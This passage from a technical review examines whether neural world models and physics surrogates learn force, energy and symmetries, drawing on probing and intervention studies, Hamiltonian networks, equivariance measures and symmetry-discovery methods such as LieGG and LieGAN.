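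*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) carried out a simpler intervention on three video generators. In videos of a ball rolling left, it shifted the activations along a direction that a probe had linked to rolling right. This could reverse the ball's motion in all three generators, which shows that they use information about which way the ball is moving. A test of force would also need to check that the size of the change in motion is right.

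Other design changes may help a network learn force without shortening its context. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* kept the bins and a long context but recorded each planet's position relative to its star. It also trained the network to predict how its own activations would change as a planet moved. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the agreement between the predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.337 to 0.544, averaged over 16 orbits. The study is a preprint and this result comes from one pretraining seed, so this is only tentative evidence that relative coordinates and the extra training help.

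### Networks with mechanics built in

Some designers build mechanics into the network instead of hoping that training will produce it. A Hamiltonian neural network outputs a single number Ĥ(q, p), a learned energy, for each position q and momentum p. Its slopes determine the motion through Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p

dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q

For a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the true energy is p²/2 + q²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, which is the law a = −x. During training, a program integrates the equations, compares the resulting trajectory with the data and adjusts Ĥ. A Lagrangian neural network works in much the same way but learns a function of positions and velocities, which in ordinary mechanics is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

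The learned energy stays constant along every predicted trajectory, apart from numerical error, because

dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

Many researchers attributed the accuracy of Hamiltonian networks to this property. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested it separately from the design's other assumptions. The paper compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output the state's rate of change without this restriction. The test systems included chains of pendulums and chains of springs, and the rollouts were 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

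Conservation of energy did not explain the advantage. At the same rollout error, Hamiltonian networks violated conservation of the true energy as much as neural ODEs did. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy, Ĥ, which can differ from the true energy. Suppose the network learns p²/2 + 1.02q²/2 for the spring, and the weight starts at rest at q = 1. The learned energy stays at 0.51, but the true energy rises from 0.50 to 0.51 as the weight reaches the centre. In larger systems, small errors in the slopes of Ĥ can add up to a much larger difference between the two energies.

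Hamilton's equations also preserve areas in the space of positions and momenta, a property called symplecticity. Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating it, but rollouts did not consistently improve, even when the violation became very small.

Second-order structure mattered more than any other assumption. It fixes dq/dt = v, where q is the position and v is the velocity, so the network learns only the acceleration. Hamiltonian networks have this structure when designers split the energy into kinetic and potential parts, and they did much worse without it. Neural ODEs with the same structure did nearly as well as the Hamiltonian networks. A gap remained on some systems described by angles, where the energy has a much simpler formula than the accelerations, but it disappeared on springs described by ordinary coordinates.

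Liu and colleagues' context length of two relies on the same fact about mechanics, that position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next. But the two studies measure different things. Gruver and colleagues' second-order networks output an acceleration by design, so its presence isn't a discovery. Their finding is about how well the networks predict.

The Hamiltonian assumption hurt performance on simulated robots, which gain and lose energy through motors and contact with the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than unrestricted neural ODEs on every robot tested, while neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. But on a pendulum with magnets and on a rotor, unrestricted neural ODEs beat both other models.

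### Energy without the second-order advantage

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* isolates the effect of energy by comparing pairs of networks that both have second-order structure. One network derives the acceleration from a learned energy, with a learned friction term for the damped pendulum, and the other outputs the acceleration directly. Both have about the same number of weights, train on the same accelerations, and start from the same state, which a third network estimates from two images. The table gives average errors over 400 predicted steps from five training runs. Position errors are in radians for pendulums and metres for the spring. For the double pendulum, they are for the upper arm.

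| System | Position error, energy-based | Position error, direct | Energy error, energy-based | Energy error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.00015 | 0.0059 |
| Damped pendulum | 0.0448 | 0.0446 | 0.00097 | 0.0058 |
| Spring | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.00022 | 0.0022 |
| Double pendulum | 0.178 | 0.180 | 0.135 | 0.138 |

The position errors largely support Gruver and colleagues, since only the simple pendulum shows a sizeable gain, of 13%. The energy errors fit their account less well, because on the spring the energy-based network has the same position error as the other network but a tenth of the energy error. The shared starting state may explain why the position errors match. If it is slightly wrong, both predictions will be in the wrong place even if each conserves energy well. Gruver and colleagues started their rollouts from known states, so their position errors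 came from the learned dynamics alone.

Conserving energy better did not help when the law's parameters changed. With a pendulum 1.5 times as long, the position error rose to about 0.99 for both networks. Neither network received the length as an input, so neither could adjust the pendulum's acceleration to match. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) notes that researchers generally fit Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks to one system at a time. Such a network can learn the motion of one pendulum accurately without learning how the motion depends on length. Both networks could handle a doubled mass, but only because the mass of a frictionless pendulum doesn't affect its motion.

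Building mechanics into a network also doesn't guarantee that its internal variables are the physical ones. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) reports that structure alone does not single out one internal description of a system. With the spring, for example, a network that learns from images could store the momentum p where its designer expects the position q, and −q where the designer expects the momentum. Hamilton's equations would still hold with the same energy, but the network's value for the force would be −p, while the physical force is −q.

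## Conserved quantities inside learned dynamics models

A linear probe estimates energy as w·h + b, where h is the list of activations in one layer. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to states of known energy. Probes for momentum and angular momentum work the same way.

A Hamiltonian network conserves a learned energy by design, and *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects* (2026) builds in conservation of linear and angular momentum for simulated cloth and soft solids. Most networks have no such structure, so finding a conserved quantity in one of them would be a discovery about what it learned, provided that the quantity arose from training.

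### Where a probe's success can come from

The energy of a spring with unit mass and stiffness is (x² + v²)/2. If x and v vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, a linear probe on the raw inputs cannot predict the energy at all, because changing the sign of x or v leaves the energy the same. Four untrained ReLU units, a common type in neural networks, can output the positive parts of x, −x, v and −v. Their sum is |x| + |v|, and a linear probe on that sum predicts the energy with an R² of 0.94.

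The raw inputs are therefore a misleading control here, because the probe's failure on them suggests that the four units learned something. Another control shuffles the labels, giving each state the energy of another. A probe that still fits has enough free weights to fit anything. Four weights can't fit random labels, so the example passes this control too. Only testing the probe on an untrained network of the same design shows that the energy was available without learning.

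Linear momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so if the network receives velocities as input, a probe can recover momentum from the raw inputs alone. Its success is then not evidence that the network has learned to represent momentum.

### Speed without direction

Momentum is harder to learn when the network sees only images. *LeHami* (2026) describes an encoder trained only to make its own future representations predictable. On a pendulum, a probe recovered the size of the angular velocity with an R² of 0.92, but it recovered the signed velocity no better than a constant guess. Training doesn't penalise the encoder for dropping the direction of motion from every representation, because the direction is then also missing from the representations it has to predict.

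A pendulum's energy depends on the square of its velocity, so an energy probe could be accurate on this encoder even though the encoder doesn't record which way the pendulum is swinging.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves a related limit for networks trained to predict the representation of a single next frame. A rendered image of an object is the same whatever the object's velocity, so no encoder can extract the velocity from one frame. The network may still compute velocity from earlier frames, but a probe on the single-frame target can't recover it.

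Both papers fix the problem by separating position from motion. *LeHami* computes its momentum variables from differences between successive representations, and those variables then contain nearly all the information about angular velocity. Because the design puts the information there, finding it there is not evidence of what ordinary training produces.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

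In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of energy in Qwen3-14B, a language model with no special training in mechanics. They gave it the positions of three masses joined by springs over 32 to 512 time steps, written as text. The model then predicted the third mass's position over the next 32 steps, while they supplied the true positions of the other two. Its predictions were more accurate when it was given a longer history.

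They recorded the model's activations just before each prediction and correlated each one with several physical quantities. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy were strongest in the middle layers and increased with longer histories. They were also higher when the forecast succeeded than when it failed, though most failed forecasts collapsed to a nearly constant position.

The result for total energy is less certain. Total energy is constant along each trajectory, so the 20 successful trajectories in the analysis provide only 20 distinct values. Among thousands of activations, a few could correlate above 0.7 with any 20 numbers by chance. Song and colleagues found much lower correlations for random values on the same scale as the energy. A fair comparison requires one random value per trajectory, held fixed over time like the energy, because a value redrawn at every step is much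 harder to match by chance.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these activations. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the prediction, which measures how strongly the predicted digits would respond to a small change in that activation. In successful forecasts, the activations most correlated with energy also tended to contribute most to the prediction. This didn't hold for activations correlated with the third mass's position or velocity, or in failed forecasts. The method only estimates the effect of changing an activation. They explain that they didn't know how to construct a direction that would steer the model along a physical quantity.

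### Overwriting a pendulum's energy

Liao and Cao (2026) carried out such an intervention in *The Objective Decides*. They trained a small network to predict the next angle θ and angular velocity ω of a frictionless pendulum from the current ones. A linear probe on the hidden layer recovered the energy, ½ω² − g cos θ, with an R² of 1.00.

The probe's weights define a direction û in the space of activations. To test whether the network uses the energy, they took a target state s and a donor state s′ and replaced the target's component along û with the donor's:

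h(s) + û[û·h(s′) − û·h(s)]

If the target's component is 0.4 and the donor's is 1.1, this adds 0.7û and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. They ran the rest of the network for one step and recorded how much a chosen output changed. Over many pairs, they correlated that change with the difference in energy between donor and target. A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and one near 0 means it doesn't. They repeated the procedure with random directions and with directions from shuffled labels, which should both give correlations of about 0.

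For next-state prediction, the correlation was −0.01. They then trained a new output layer (head) on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point (the largest angle it reaches), which depends only on its energy. With this head, the same intervention gave a correlation of 0.97. The table shows their results for other systems, including the LC circuit (a coil and a capacitor), which obeys the same equation as a spring.

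| System | Quantity | Probe R² | Effect on next state | Effect on new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| LC circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Wave on a line | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

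The central-force particle and the Kepler orbit obey the same inverse-square law, so their rows are not fully independent. Liao and Cao also describe the Kepler orbit as chaotic, which an orbit around a fixed centre never is. In the wave row, the R² of 0.99 comes from a network trained to predict energy. The network trained to predict the next state reached only 0.13, so this row doesn't show a network that encodes energy without using it.

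The size of the effect on the new head also depends on how Liao and Cao measured it. A more conservative estimate gave 0.17 for the pendulum instead of 0.97. In another comparison, the effect fell from 0.70 with 16 hidden units to 0.19 with 64, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the drop to redundancy, since a larger network can store energy along several directions and overwriting one leaves the others intact. Redundancy could also hide a real effect on the next state, but they found none when they overwrote 5 or 16 directions at once.

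### Does a next-state predictor need energy?

An obvious objection is that this result was inevitable. The pendulum's law is dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −g sin θ, and neither equation contains the energy. A network that receives θ and ω can therefore predict the motion without using the energy, which is conserved as a consequence of the motion. A program that applied Newton's law exactly would also fail this test of energy use, so failing it isn't evidence that a network hasn't learned the law.

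Liao and Cao accept that the full state makes energy redundant, but deny that their result is trivial. They argue that the same direction in the same activations goes from having no effect to having a large one when the objective changes. This is true, but the objective changed only for the new head. The original network kept its weights and predictions, and used energy no more than before. A head trained to output a function of the energy will depend on the energy, and it can do so because the energy can be decoded from the activations, as the probe had already shown.

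Training separate networks on the two objectives gives better evidence, but Liao and Cao report probes of both only for the wave equation. That equation is linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current values, and the network doesn't need to compute the squares that make up the energy to predict it. The difference in R² (0.13 versus 0.99) still suggests that the training objective affects whether a network computes the energy. For the pendulum, the hidden layer may carry the energy for the same reason as the four units in the spring example, and Liao and Cao don't report probing an untrained network.

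### How the output affects the test

The second argument is a rule for predicting which quantities will affect the next state. If a quantity is roughly a weighted sum of the outputs, as linear momentum is when the network outputs velocities, overwriting it changes the output for purely algebraic reasons. If it is a nonlinear function of the outputs with no linear part, as energy is for the pendulum, overwriting it has no effect.

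The rule may be due as much to the measurement as to the network. Liao and Cao measure the change in one coordinate of the predicted state. If a network used energy to set the pendulum's speed, a donor with more energy would make the predicted velocity more positive when the pendulum was swinging one way and more negative when it was swinging the other. Over many pairs these changes would cancel, and the correlation would be near zero. Calculating the energy of the predicted state and checking whether it moves towards the donor's would avoid this problem.

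For linear momentum in a system of two masses and a spring, the paper reports a value of −1.02 in one place and −0.69 in another. A correlation can't be below −1, so the first figure must be some other quantity or a mistake. Either way, the negative sign is odd, because it means that a donor with more momentum lowered the output. The paper treats this case as a confound, not as evidence that the model uses momentum.

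They then replaced the output, which had been the next state, with asinh(P), a nonlinear function of the momentum P, and the effect became +0.60. This changed the task as well as the output's algebra, although they present it as a change to the algebra alone.

### Poseidon-B

Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a PDE foundation model with 158 million weights that other researchers had trained. They used 512 trajectories of an incompressible Navier–Stokes fluid whose kinetic energy is approximately conserved. A probe at the model's deepest layer recovered the kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. When they overwrote the energy value at that layer, its correlation was 0.06 with the model's own prediction and 0.85 with the output of a new head trained on the same activations.

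It is useful that the result holds in a large model the researchers didn't train themselves. However, Poseidon-B is a U-Net, so it has extra connections that carry information around its deepest layer. Changing that layer may have little effect on the model's output because much of the necessary information can travel through those connections instead, whereas the new head reads the changed layer directly.

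They also compared two depths, using artificial velocity fields as input. Each slope below is the change in output per unit change in the quantity.

| Layer | Kinetic energy | Total of one velocity component |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest | 0.0032 | −0.0007 |
| Near the output | 0.0002 | 0.1582 |

The total is a weighted sum of the outputs, so under the rule, overwriting it should have an effect. It does near the output, but not at the deepest layer. Liao and Cao explain that the nonlinear layers between that layer and the output break the simple relationship. Whether the rule holds therefore also depends on where in the network the researcher intervenes.

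### Twelve models and a shortcut

The third argument concerns prediction outside the training range. Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but six of the models relied on the shortcut. When the shortcut stopped working, those six had an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six had an accuracy of 1.00.

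The researchers told them apart using the "deployment gap", which is the effect on the invariant-related output minus the effect on the ordinary one. The gap was about −0.13 for the failing models and 0.66 for the others, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. Because the models form two tight groups, this correlation mostly reflects the difference between the groups.

The experiment shows clearly that a model can fail even when a probe is perfect. It is weaker evidence about physics, because the task was built around a shortcut and didn't involve forecasting a physical system over time. Liao and Cao advise other researchers to interpret a large gap as a sign that the model represents a quantity but does not use it, but in this experiment the models with a large gap are the ones that do use it.

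### Searching DreamerV3 for a conserved quantity

A probe needs labels, so it can find only quantities the researcher has already chosen. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) searches for a conserved quantity without labels. Bao trained DreamerV3, a world-model design, on 204 short videos of a swinging pendulum. The network keeps an internal state that it can update from each new frame or, in a rollout, from its own predictions. A single frame doesn't show the pendulum's velocity, so the network has to infer it from several.

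The search looks for a quantity that varies between trajectories but not within them. Each candidate gets the score

(average variance within a trajectory) / (total variance)

Suppose a quantity takes the values 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 on one swing and 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 on another. The variance within each swing is about 0.0067 and the total variance is about 1.0067, so the score, which is the first divided by the second, is about 0.007. A quantity that takes the same three values on both swings scores 1. Without the division by total variance, a constant would get the best possible score, 0.

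Each candidate was a polynomial of degree four or less in the twelve directions along which the internal state varied most, written as a weighted sum of 1,819 terms. Finding the weights with the lowest score is a standard eigenvalue problem. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so Bao chose among the eight best solutions by checking which fitted the network's own one-step changes through a relationship like Hamilton's equations.

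He compared the chosen quantity with the pendulum's energy only afterwards. The correlations were 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975 in three trained networks. In six untrained networks they ranged from 0.170 to 0.908, and four passed the threshold of 0.7 that he had carried over from earlier work. He puts more weight on the consistency of the trained networks than on the narrow gap between 0.908 and 0.967. He gives no significance test because there were so few networks.

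To test whether the search would find an apparently conserved quantity in any network, Bao also trained three networks on a pendulum that loses 17% of its energy per swing. Every trajectory ends at rest at the same point, so a continuous quantity conserved along all of them must have the same value everywhere, which leaves no meaningful quantity to find. The quantities the search returned had a correlation with energy of at most 0.09, and their best score on new trajectories was at least 0.98, compared with 0.012 or less for the frictionless pendulum.

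The damping test shows that the search's results depend on the physics. It is weaker evidence about the network, because the network received every real frame during these measurements. The true pendulum conserves energy, so any internal state that accurately tracks its angle and velocity will contain a conserved quantity, even if the network's updates don't preserve one. In rollouts, where the network received no new frames, the quantity drifted.

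### Correcting the drift

Bao then tested whether the drift matters. At each step of a rollout, he moved the internal state z part of the way back towards the surface where the quantity C has its starting value C₀:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C(z)/‖∇C(z)‖²

Here ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the highest value tested, the error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Random polynomials, applied in the same way, raised the error by a median of 54%. The quantities recovered from the damped networks changed the error by 0.5%.

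The third network is an exception. Seven of its 20 random constraints also lowered the error at the highest strength, the best by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the recovered quantity. Bao doesn't know why. He also fitted C on the same 52 trajectories that he used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new trajectories could be smaller.

This correction can help even if the network doesn't use energy. The earlier faulty spring recurrence, whose swing grew 1.6-fold in 1,000 steps, never computes an energy, but rescaling each result to keep the energy constant would remove the growth. Bao's result is evidence that breaking the conservation law contributes to the error, and that the network's internal state contains enough information to correct part of that error.

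### The Doppler law in a radar model

The radar study by Chen and colleagues more directly examines a quantity that the output does depend on. Their network receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person. Under the Doppler law, a body part moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the signal's frequency by f = 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither v nor f appears explicitly in the training data. The speed isn't conserved, but the law determines exactly how the output should change with it.

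The researchers rescaled the movement towards or away from the radar by factors from −1.16 to 1.16 and left the sideways movement unchanged. Outside this range, the fastest movements would exceed the 2.6 m/s that the radar can resolve. Within it, the network scored 0.988, where 1 means perfect agreement with the law. The network stopped following the law closely outside the range, which could be due to the radar's limit, unfamiliar inputs, or both.

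Movement sideways to the radar shouldn't shift the frequency. When Chen and colleagues removed the movement towards the radar and rescaled only the sideways part, the predicted frequency hardly changed. A network that had only linked faster walking with higher frequencies would probably have predicted a larger change.

Copying the activations of 9 of the network's 18 components from the rescaled run recovered 91% of the score. Copying only the other nine left the prediction almost unchanged, so the score fell by 3.50, to well below zero. Copying activations from unrelated moments didn't work either, which shows that the match between the two recordings matters.

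Probes suggest how the network obtains the speed. No single attention head (a unit that combines information from different moments or markers) gave an R² above 0.213 for marker speed, but the heads among the nine components together gave 0.761. Copying only where those heads attend lowered the score by 0.35, while copying only the information they pass on lowered it by 1.31. Chen and colleagues think the heads compare moments separated by short gaps for fast movement and longer gaps for slow movement. This is a plausible way to calculate speed from positions, but they didn't directly test whether the gaps vary this way.

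The copied activations contain more than speed, because rescaling a movement also changes the later positions. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate a speed variable inside the network. The score uses only the signal's average frequency and leaves out finer features such as its spread.

### What counts as use

The three main tests set different standards.

| Study | What the researcher changes | What counts as evidence of use |
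|---|---|---|
| Liao and Cao | One direction in a layer | The output follows the donor's value |
| Bao | The internal state at each rollout step | Holding the quantity constant reduces the error |
| Chen and colleagues | Speeds in the input, and activations copied from that run | The output changes as the law requires, and a few components carry the change |

Changing an internal quantity meets none of these standards unless the researcher also examines the output. Joseph and colleagues changed the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2 and checked the result with a test probe trained on separate data. Steering with the directions from about 20 other probes reduced the average difference between the test probe's reading and the intended direction from 83° to about 12°. The change was therefore detectable by a probe that hadn't been used to define it, but the experiment didn't test whether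 V-JEPA 2's predictions changed to match.

The standards can give very different results, as the faulty spring recurrence shows. It has no intermediate value for energy, so Liao and Cao's test has nothing to overwrite. Bao's correction would improve it. The recurrence would also pass a simple version of the radar test, because doubling the two input positions doubles the output, as the spring law requires.

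The exact force equation would give the same results on the first and third tests, and the correction in the second could also help it if its numerical steps made the energy drift. So none of the three tests distinguishes the recurrence from the law. Overwriting the force would, because only the force equation computes it. Chen and colleagues come closest to such a test, because speed appears in the Doppler law itself, but they would need to change the encoded speed without changing the encoded positions.

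## Symmetries that networks learn from data

Many physical systems conserve momentum, angular momentum and energy because their laws have symmetries. A symmetry of a law is a change that leaves the law the same, such as moving the whole system a metre to the left or turning it by 30°. If a law is the same everywhere and in every direction, moving or turning the input of a correct predictor must move or turn its output in the same way. This property, called equivariance, includes invariance, where the output should not change, as with the energy of a rotated molecule.

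Any network that has learned such a law must pass this test, but passing doesn't show which law the network has learned. A network that has learned an inverse-cube law of gravity could also pass, as it could with the surprise tests.

### Noether's theorem and its conditions

Emmy Noether's theorem applies to systems whose motion follows from an action, a single number assigned to each possible path. In ordinary mechanics, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time, and small changes to the true path leave it unchanged to first order. If a continuous family of transformations leaves the action unchanged, the motion conserves a corresponding quantity. Shifts in space correspond to momentum, rotations to angular momentum, and shifts in time to energy. The theorem doesn't cover reflections, because a reflection can't be made arbitrarily small.

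*GLOBE* (2025) uses Noether's theorem to argue that any model of physics must be equivariant under translation. This is a good reason to want equivariance, but equivariance alone doesn't make a network conserve anything. The theorem requires dynamics that follow from an action, and those of a network that maps one state to the next generally don't. Consider a rule that moves a particle by its velocity and then multiplies the velocity by 0.9. The rule is the same everywhere, in every direction and at every step, yet the particle loses 10% of its momentum and 19% of its kinetic energy each time.

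Trained networks show the same separation. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tested 64 pretrained networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. One test rotates the atoms and checks whether the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with them. Another stretches a bond and checks whether the force matches the slope of the predicted energy. If forces aren't the slope of any energy, atoms can gain energy by moving around a closed loop. A perfect score is 1.

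| Model | How it obtains forces | Rotation | Force matches energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | Slope of energy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| eSEN-sm, conserving | Slope of energy | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| eSEN-sm, direct | Direct output | 0.932 | 0.006 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Slope of energy | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| ORB-v3, direct | Direct output | 0.000 | 0.208 |

The two eSEN models respond almost equally well to rotation, but only one has forces that match its energy. The other, the direct model, has forces that don't change with time, but under Noether's theorem that alone doesn't guarantee that it conserves energy.

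### Equivariance error and the Lie derivative

To measure the error for a particular transformation g, a tester transforms the input, runs the network f, undoes the transformation on the output and compares the result with the original output:

error = ‖g⁻¹f(gx) − f(x)‖

The Lie derivative measures the same thing for an infinitesimal transformation. If g_t is a shift or rotation by an amount t, then

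Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0

Suppose f predicts a particle's next position on a line from its current position x. Shifting the input by t and undoing the shift on the output gives f(x + t) − t. The finite error is therefore |f(x + t) − t − f(x)|, and the Lie derivative is f′(x) − 1. The Lie derivative is zero everywhere only if f(x) = x + c, which moves the particle by the same amount wherever it is. If f(x) = 1.01x + c, the Lie derivative is 0.01, and a shift of 10 gives an error of 0.1.

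A test that uses finite shifts can miss an error if the shifts are the wrong size. For f(x) = x + c + 0.01 sin(2πx), every whole-number shift gives an error of zero, but the Lie derivative reaches 0.063. However, the Lie derivative cannot test for reflection symmetry, because no series of small steps produces a reflection.

### Image classifiers and aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applied this measure to 410 image classifiers. The classifiers label photographs and don't predict physical motion, so the study is about how networks learn symmetry in general. They included convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and designs such as transformers that don't do so throughout.

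More accurate classifiers had smaller translation equivariance errors. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than the others. Larger networks, more data and better training reduced the error more than a design change meant to reduce it. The correlation doesn't show that equivariance made the classifiers more accurate, since more data and better training could improve both.

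Gruver and colleagues trace much of the error to aliasing, in which a wave too fine for a grid looks like a coarser one. On a grid of eight points, for example, a wave with six cycles has the same values as a wave with two cycles running the other way. Shifting the recorded image changes the wave as if the original had moved a third as far in the opposite direction. Nonlinear layers create fine waves even from smooth inputs, so aliasing affects convolutional networks too. Tests that shift images by whole pixels don't detect this, much as whole-number shifts didn't detect the sine above.

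To find the layers responsible, they used a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x)

where df describes how f amplifies or shrinks small changes. The total error is therefore a sum of one contribution per layer. In convolutional networks, most came from nonlinear layers and from layers that reduce the image's resolution.

The classifiers were also less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike those they had trained on. These gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

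### Learned symmetry in networks for atoms

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports a similar link between equivariance and accuracy in a network that predicts molecular energies and forces. As the training set grew from one to four million molecules, the equivariance error of the network's internal representations fell and its predictions became more accurate. Again, the extra data could explain both changes.

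Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how much imperfectly learned symmetry contributes to a network's error. They trained PET, a transformer that models atomic structures and has no built-in rotational symmetry, on randomly rotated structures. To measure the equivariance error, they rotated each test structure in many ways, rotated the outputs back and took the standard deviation of the results. The median ratio of this error to the network's overall error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, so imperfect symmetry was not the main source of error.

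This seems to conflict with the score of 0.000 for PET-OAM-XL in the table, but the two studies tested different versions of PET and used very different scales. Hänseroth and Dreßler calculate each score as exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation from perfect symmetry and λ is 0.001 for the symmetry tests, so a deviation of only 0.005 scores below 0.01. Most designs with rotation built in score above 0.98. A learned symmetry can be good enough for accurate predictions while being far less exact than a built-in one.

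PET learned its symmetry quite suddenly. For about the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), its force outputs behaved mostly like numbers that stay the same under rotation. They then began to behave like vectors.

A low equivariance error can be misleading. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict the part of a molecule's electron density that varies most rapidly with direction, its accuracy did not improve in 2,000 epochs, but its equivariance error fell. This happened because its outputs shrank towards zero, and an output of zero is perfectly equivariant. The network learned the target only after they gave it inputs with finer angular detail.

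### When small symmetry errors grow

Symmetry errors that are small in one step can become large over a rollout. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) tested a Fourier neural operator trained on symmetry-transformed copies of its data. The network's equivariance error was 1.4% of the per-step change in the state. Starting from a symmetric state, which the true law keeps symmetric, the network produced an asymmetry of 0.024 after one step, 0.17 after 10 and 0.84 after 100.

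Removing the asymmetry at every step cut the relative error at time 30 from 1.51 to 0.201, so the broken symmetry accounted for most of the error in this test. The flow probably contributed to the asymmetry's growth, since an unstable flow amplifies any small asymmetry.

A version with the symmetry built in also needed less data. It reached a one-step error of 0.0062 with 4 to 7 training trajectories, while the version trained on transformed copies needed 13 to 71. According to the paper, the 13 to 71 range is unreliable because that network's error depended only weakly on the amount of data.

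### The symmetry of the law and the symmetry of the data

A network can also learn only the symmetries that its training data have. In *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer to predict two-dimensional fluid flows, without adding shifted or rotated copies of the data. Both networks learned translation symmetry well, with a median error of about 1% or less on compressible flows, even though the starting conditions weren't spread evenly over space.

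Results were very different for rotations and reflections of flows that obey the Navier–Stokes equations. The equations have all eight symmetries of a square, but the starting conditions had only four: no change, a half turn and the two diagonal reflections. The networks learned these four and failed on quarter turns and on reflections across the horizontal and vertical axes, where the squared error rose by a factor of nearly 10,000.

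The networks had therefore learned the symmetries of the data rather than those of the law. A test on similar flows would not reveal this, because those flows share the same directional bias. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) similarly notes that training on transformed copies of the data gives only approximate equivariance, which may fail beyond the training data. A symmetry built into the network holds for any input.

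Amarel and colleagues also examined how training led to this failure. They asked whether a training step on one flow x would reduce the error on its transformed copy gx, using the quantity

∇C(gx) · M⁻¹∇C(x)

Here C is the training error, ∇C is its gradient with respect to the weights, and M adjusts for how strongly the weights affect the outputs. A value near zero means training on one flow teaches the network almost nothing about the other. The values were near zero for exactly the four transformations the networks failed to learn.

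The bias in the data can't be the whole explanation, since the starting conditions weren't symmetric under translation either. The networks' designs probably helped with translation, because convolutions reuse the same weights at different positions and the transformer also begins with a convolution. Neither network reuses weights across rotations.

### LieGG: solving for a network's symmetries

All these tests require the researcher to choose a symmetry in advance. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, instead treat the symmetry as the unknown. They describe a continuous transformation by a matrix h, called its generator, which changes a point x to approximately x + t·hx for a small t. If the network's output F doesn't change under the transformation, then at every data point

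Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

The method sets the Lie derivative of F to zero and solves for the generator. Each data point gives one linear equation for the entries of h.

The function F = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero on a circle. The point (1, 0) gives h₁₁ = 0, the point (0, 1) gives h₂₂ = 0, and a point halfway between them gives h₁₂ + h₂₁ = 0. These equations leave only multiples of the matrix that generates rotations. For a trained network, the equations rarely have an exact solution, so LieGG uses a singular value decomposition to find the generators that come closest to satisfying them.

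LieGG recovered the generators of five-dimensional rotations from an ordinary network trained on an artificial function of two five-dimensional vectors. It also found two-dimensional rotation in networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, but the symmetry it found in a shallow network included some stretching and shearing. A deeper network with four times as many weights gave a cleaner rotation, though neither network was fully invariant. For images, Moskalev and colleagues limited the search to linear transformations of the image plane, each defined by only four numbers.

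LieGG examines the network only at the data points, so a symmetry it finds may not hold elsewhere. It can't find reflections. A network with a constant output would satisfy the equations for every matrix, so a researcher also needs to check that the network has learned the task.

### LieGAN: searching the data

LieGAN, which Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, examines the data instead. It learns generators L₁, L₂ and so on, and combines them with random weights wᵢ to make transformations

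g = exp(Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ)

It applies each transformation to an input x and its correct output y. A second network, the discriminator D, tries to distinguish the transformed pairs from the originals. The discriminator tries to maximise the following average, and the generators are adjusted to minimise it:

E[log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(gx, gy))]

If the discriminator can't tell the pairs apart, the transformations preserve the distribution of the data. Transformations that leave the data unchanged would also fool the discriminator, so the training penalizes them. Another penalty discourages the generators from duplicating one another.

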